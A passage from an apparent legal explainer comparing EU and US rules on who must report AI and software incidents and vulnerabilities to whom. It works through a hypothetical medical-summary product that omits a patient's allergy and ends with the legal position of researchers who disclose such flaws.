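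These rules will not yet help anyone in December 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

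### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computation. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

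The definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that injures someone, and theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. Application deployers and users don't receive the developers' incident reports, but developers must publish some basic information about each new frontier model, including its intended uses.

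New York's RAISE Act gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after determining that one has occurred. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026. Like SB 53, the Act requires developers to report incidents to the government but not to the firms that use their models.

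### Who must tell whom

| Rule | Who must tell | Who hears | About what | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | Manufacturer, usually the integrator | Component's maker | Any vulnerability found in the component | No, from 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | CSIRT, ENISA and affected users | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Yes |
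| NIS 2 Directive | Larger hosting platforms | Authorities and, where appropriate, customers | Significant security incidents | Yes, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model provider | Firms building on the model | Capabilities and limitations | Yes, with extra time for older models |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | Serious incidents | Yes |
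| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | System's provider and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Serious incidents | Not in practice |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | New York State | Safety incidents | No, from 1 January 2027 |

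Only three of these rules require anyone to pass information downstream. Article 14 requires it only after an attack or a severe security incident, and NIS 2 only after a significant security incident. Under Article 53, the information reaches integrators only if they read the documentation. No rule in the table clearly requires a model provider to contact integrators promptly about a dangerous flaw that no attacker has used.

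### Which duties the missing allergy would trigger

Suppose the hospital is in the EU, the researcher reports the allergy flaw in December 2026, and no patient has yet had a reaction. The model provider should arguably describe the flaw in its Article 53 documentation. It has nothing to report under Article 55, because there hasn't been a serious incident. The rules in the table probably don't require it to tell the 50 firms that sell medical summaries.

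The software firm's duties depend on what kind of product NoteBrief is. If doctors use it only through a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply. If the hospital installs it, the act may apply, but ordinary letters from a clinic aren't malicious exploitation, so they wouldn't trigger a report on that ground. It is arguable whether a summary that omits an allergy is a severe incident affecting the "integrity" of important data, but the case for reporting seems weak because the original letter is intact.

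If NoteBrief is legally a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act excludes it, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies and protects the patient much better. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities, including malfunctions that might have led to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. If the firm corrects the product to reduce such a danger, it must also send a safety notice to its users, including the hospital, even if there was no attack. Whether a summarising product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so a firm that markets NoteBrief as an office tool might avoid these duties even if doctors use it when prescribing.

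If a patient then has a serious allergic reaction, Article 55 would require the model provider to tell the AI Office, but only if the model has systemic risk and the provider learns of the reaction. The AI Act doesn't yet require the hospital to inform the software firm. The hospital may have to report the event under national health law, and its duty of care to patients would make silence hard to defend. SB 53 wouldn't apply even if the provider were Californian, because one allergic reaction is far below its threshold.

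Malicious use would change the result. If someone deliberately sent letters in the bad layout, and NoteBrief were an installed product but not a medical device, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act could require the firm to warn the authorities within 24 hours and also tell the hospital. The Act wouldn't require the hospital to pass the warning on to patients. The other 49 firms wouldn't have to report anything unless someone attacked their products too.

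The software firm can fill part of the gap by contract. It could ask the model provider to tell it, within a fixed number of days, about any confirmed flaw that could injure people. Even without such a term, a provider that follows every reporting rule may still face a claim for damages if it knew of a danger and said nothing.

### The researcher's position

A researcher who finds a flaw usually has no legal duty to report it to anyone, though an employment contract, a professional code or the terms of a testing programme can create one. From 11 December 2027, Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act will let anyone report a vulnerability in a covered product to a CSIRT or ENISA. If the report concerns active exploitation, the CSIRT must promptly inform the manufacturer. Reporting this way may be useful when a company does not answer emails, but a report about a hosted model might not qualify.

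Testing and disclosure can still get a researcher into legal trouble. Entering a system without permission may be a crime, and breaking a service's terms can lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. Using real patients' data in tests raises privacy law issues, and publishing a company's confidential material may lead to a trade secrets claim. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover tests for flaws unrelated to security. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, making a voluntary report doesn't in itself increase the reporter's liability, but the Act doesn't excuse crimes committed during testing. A researcher can avoid most of these risks by using invented letters, an authorised account and no more runs than necessary, but should get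 a lawyer's advice before doing anything the terms forbid.
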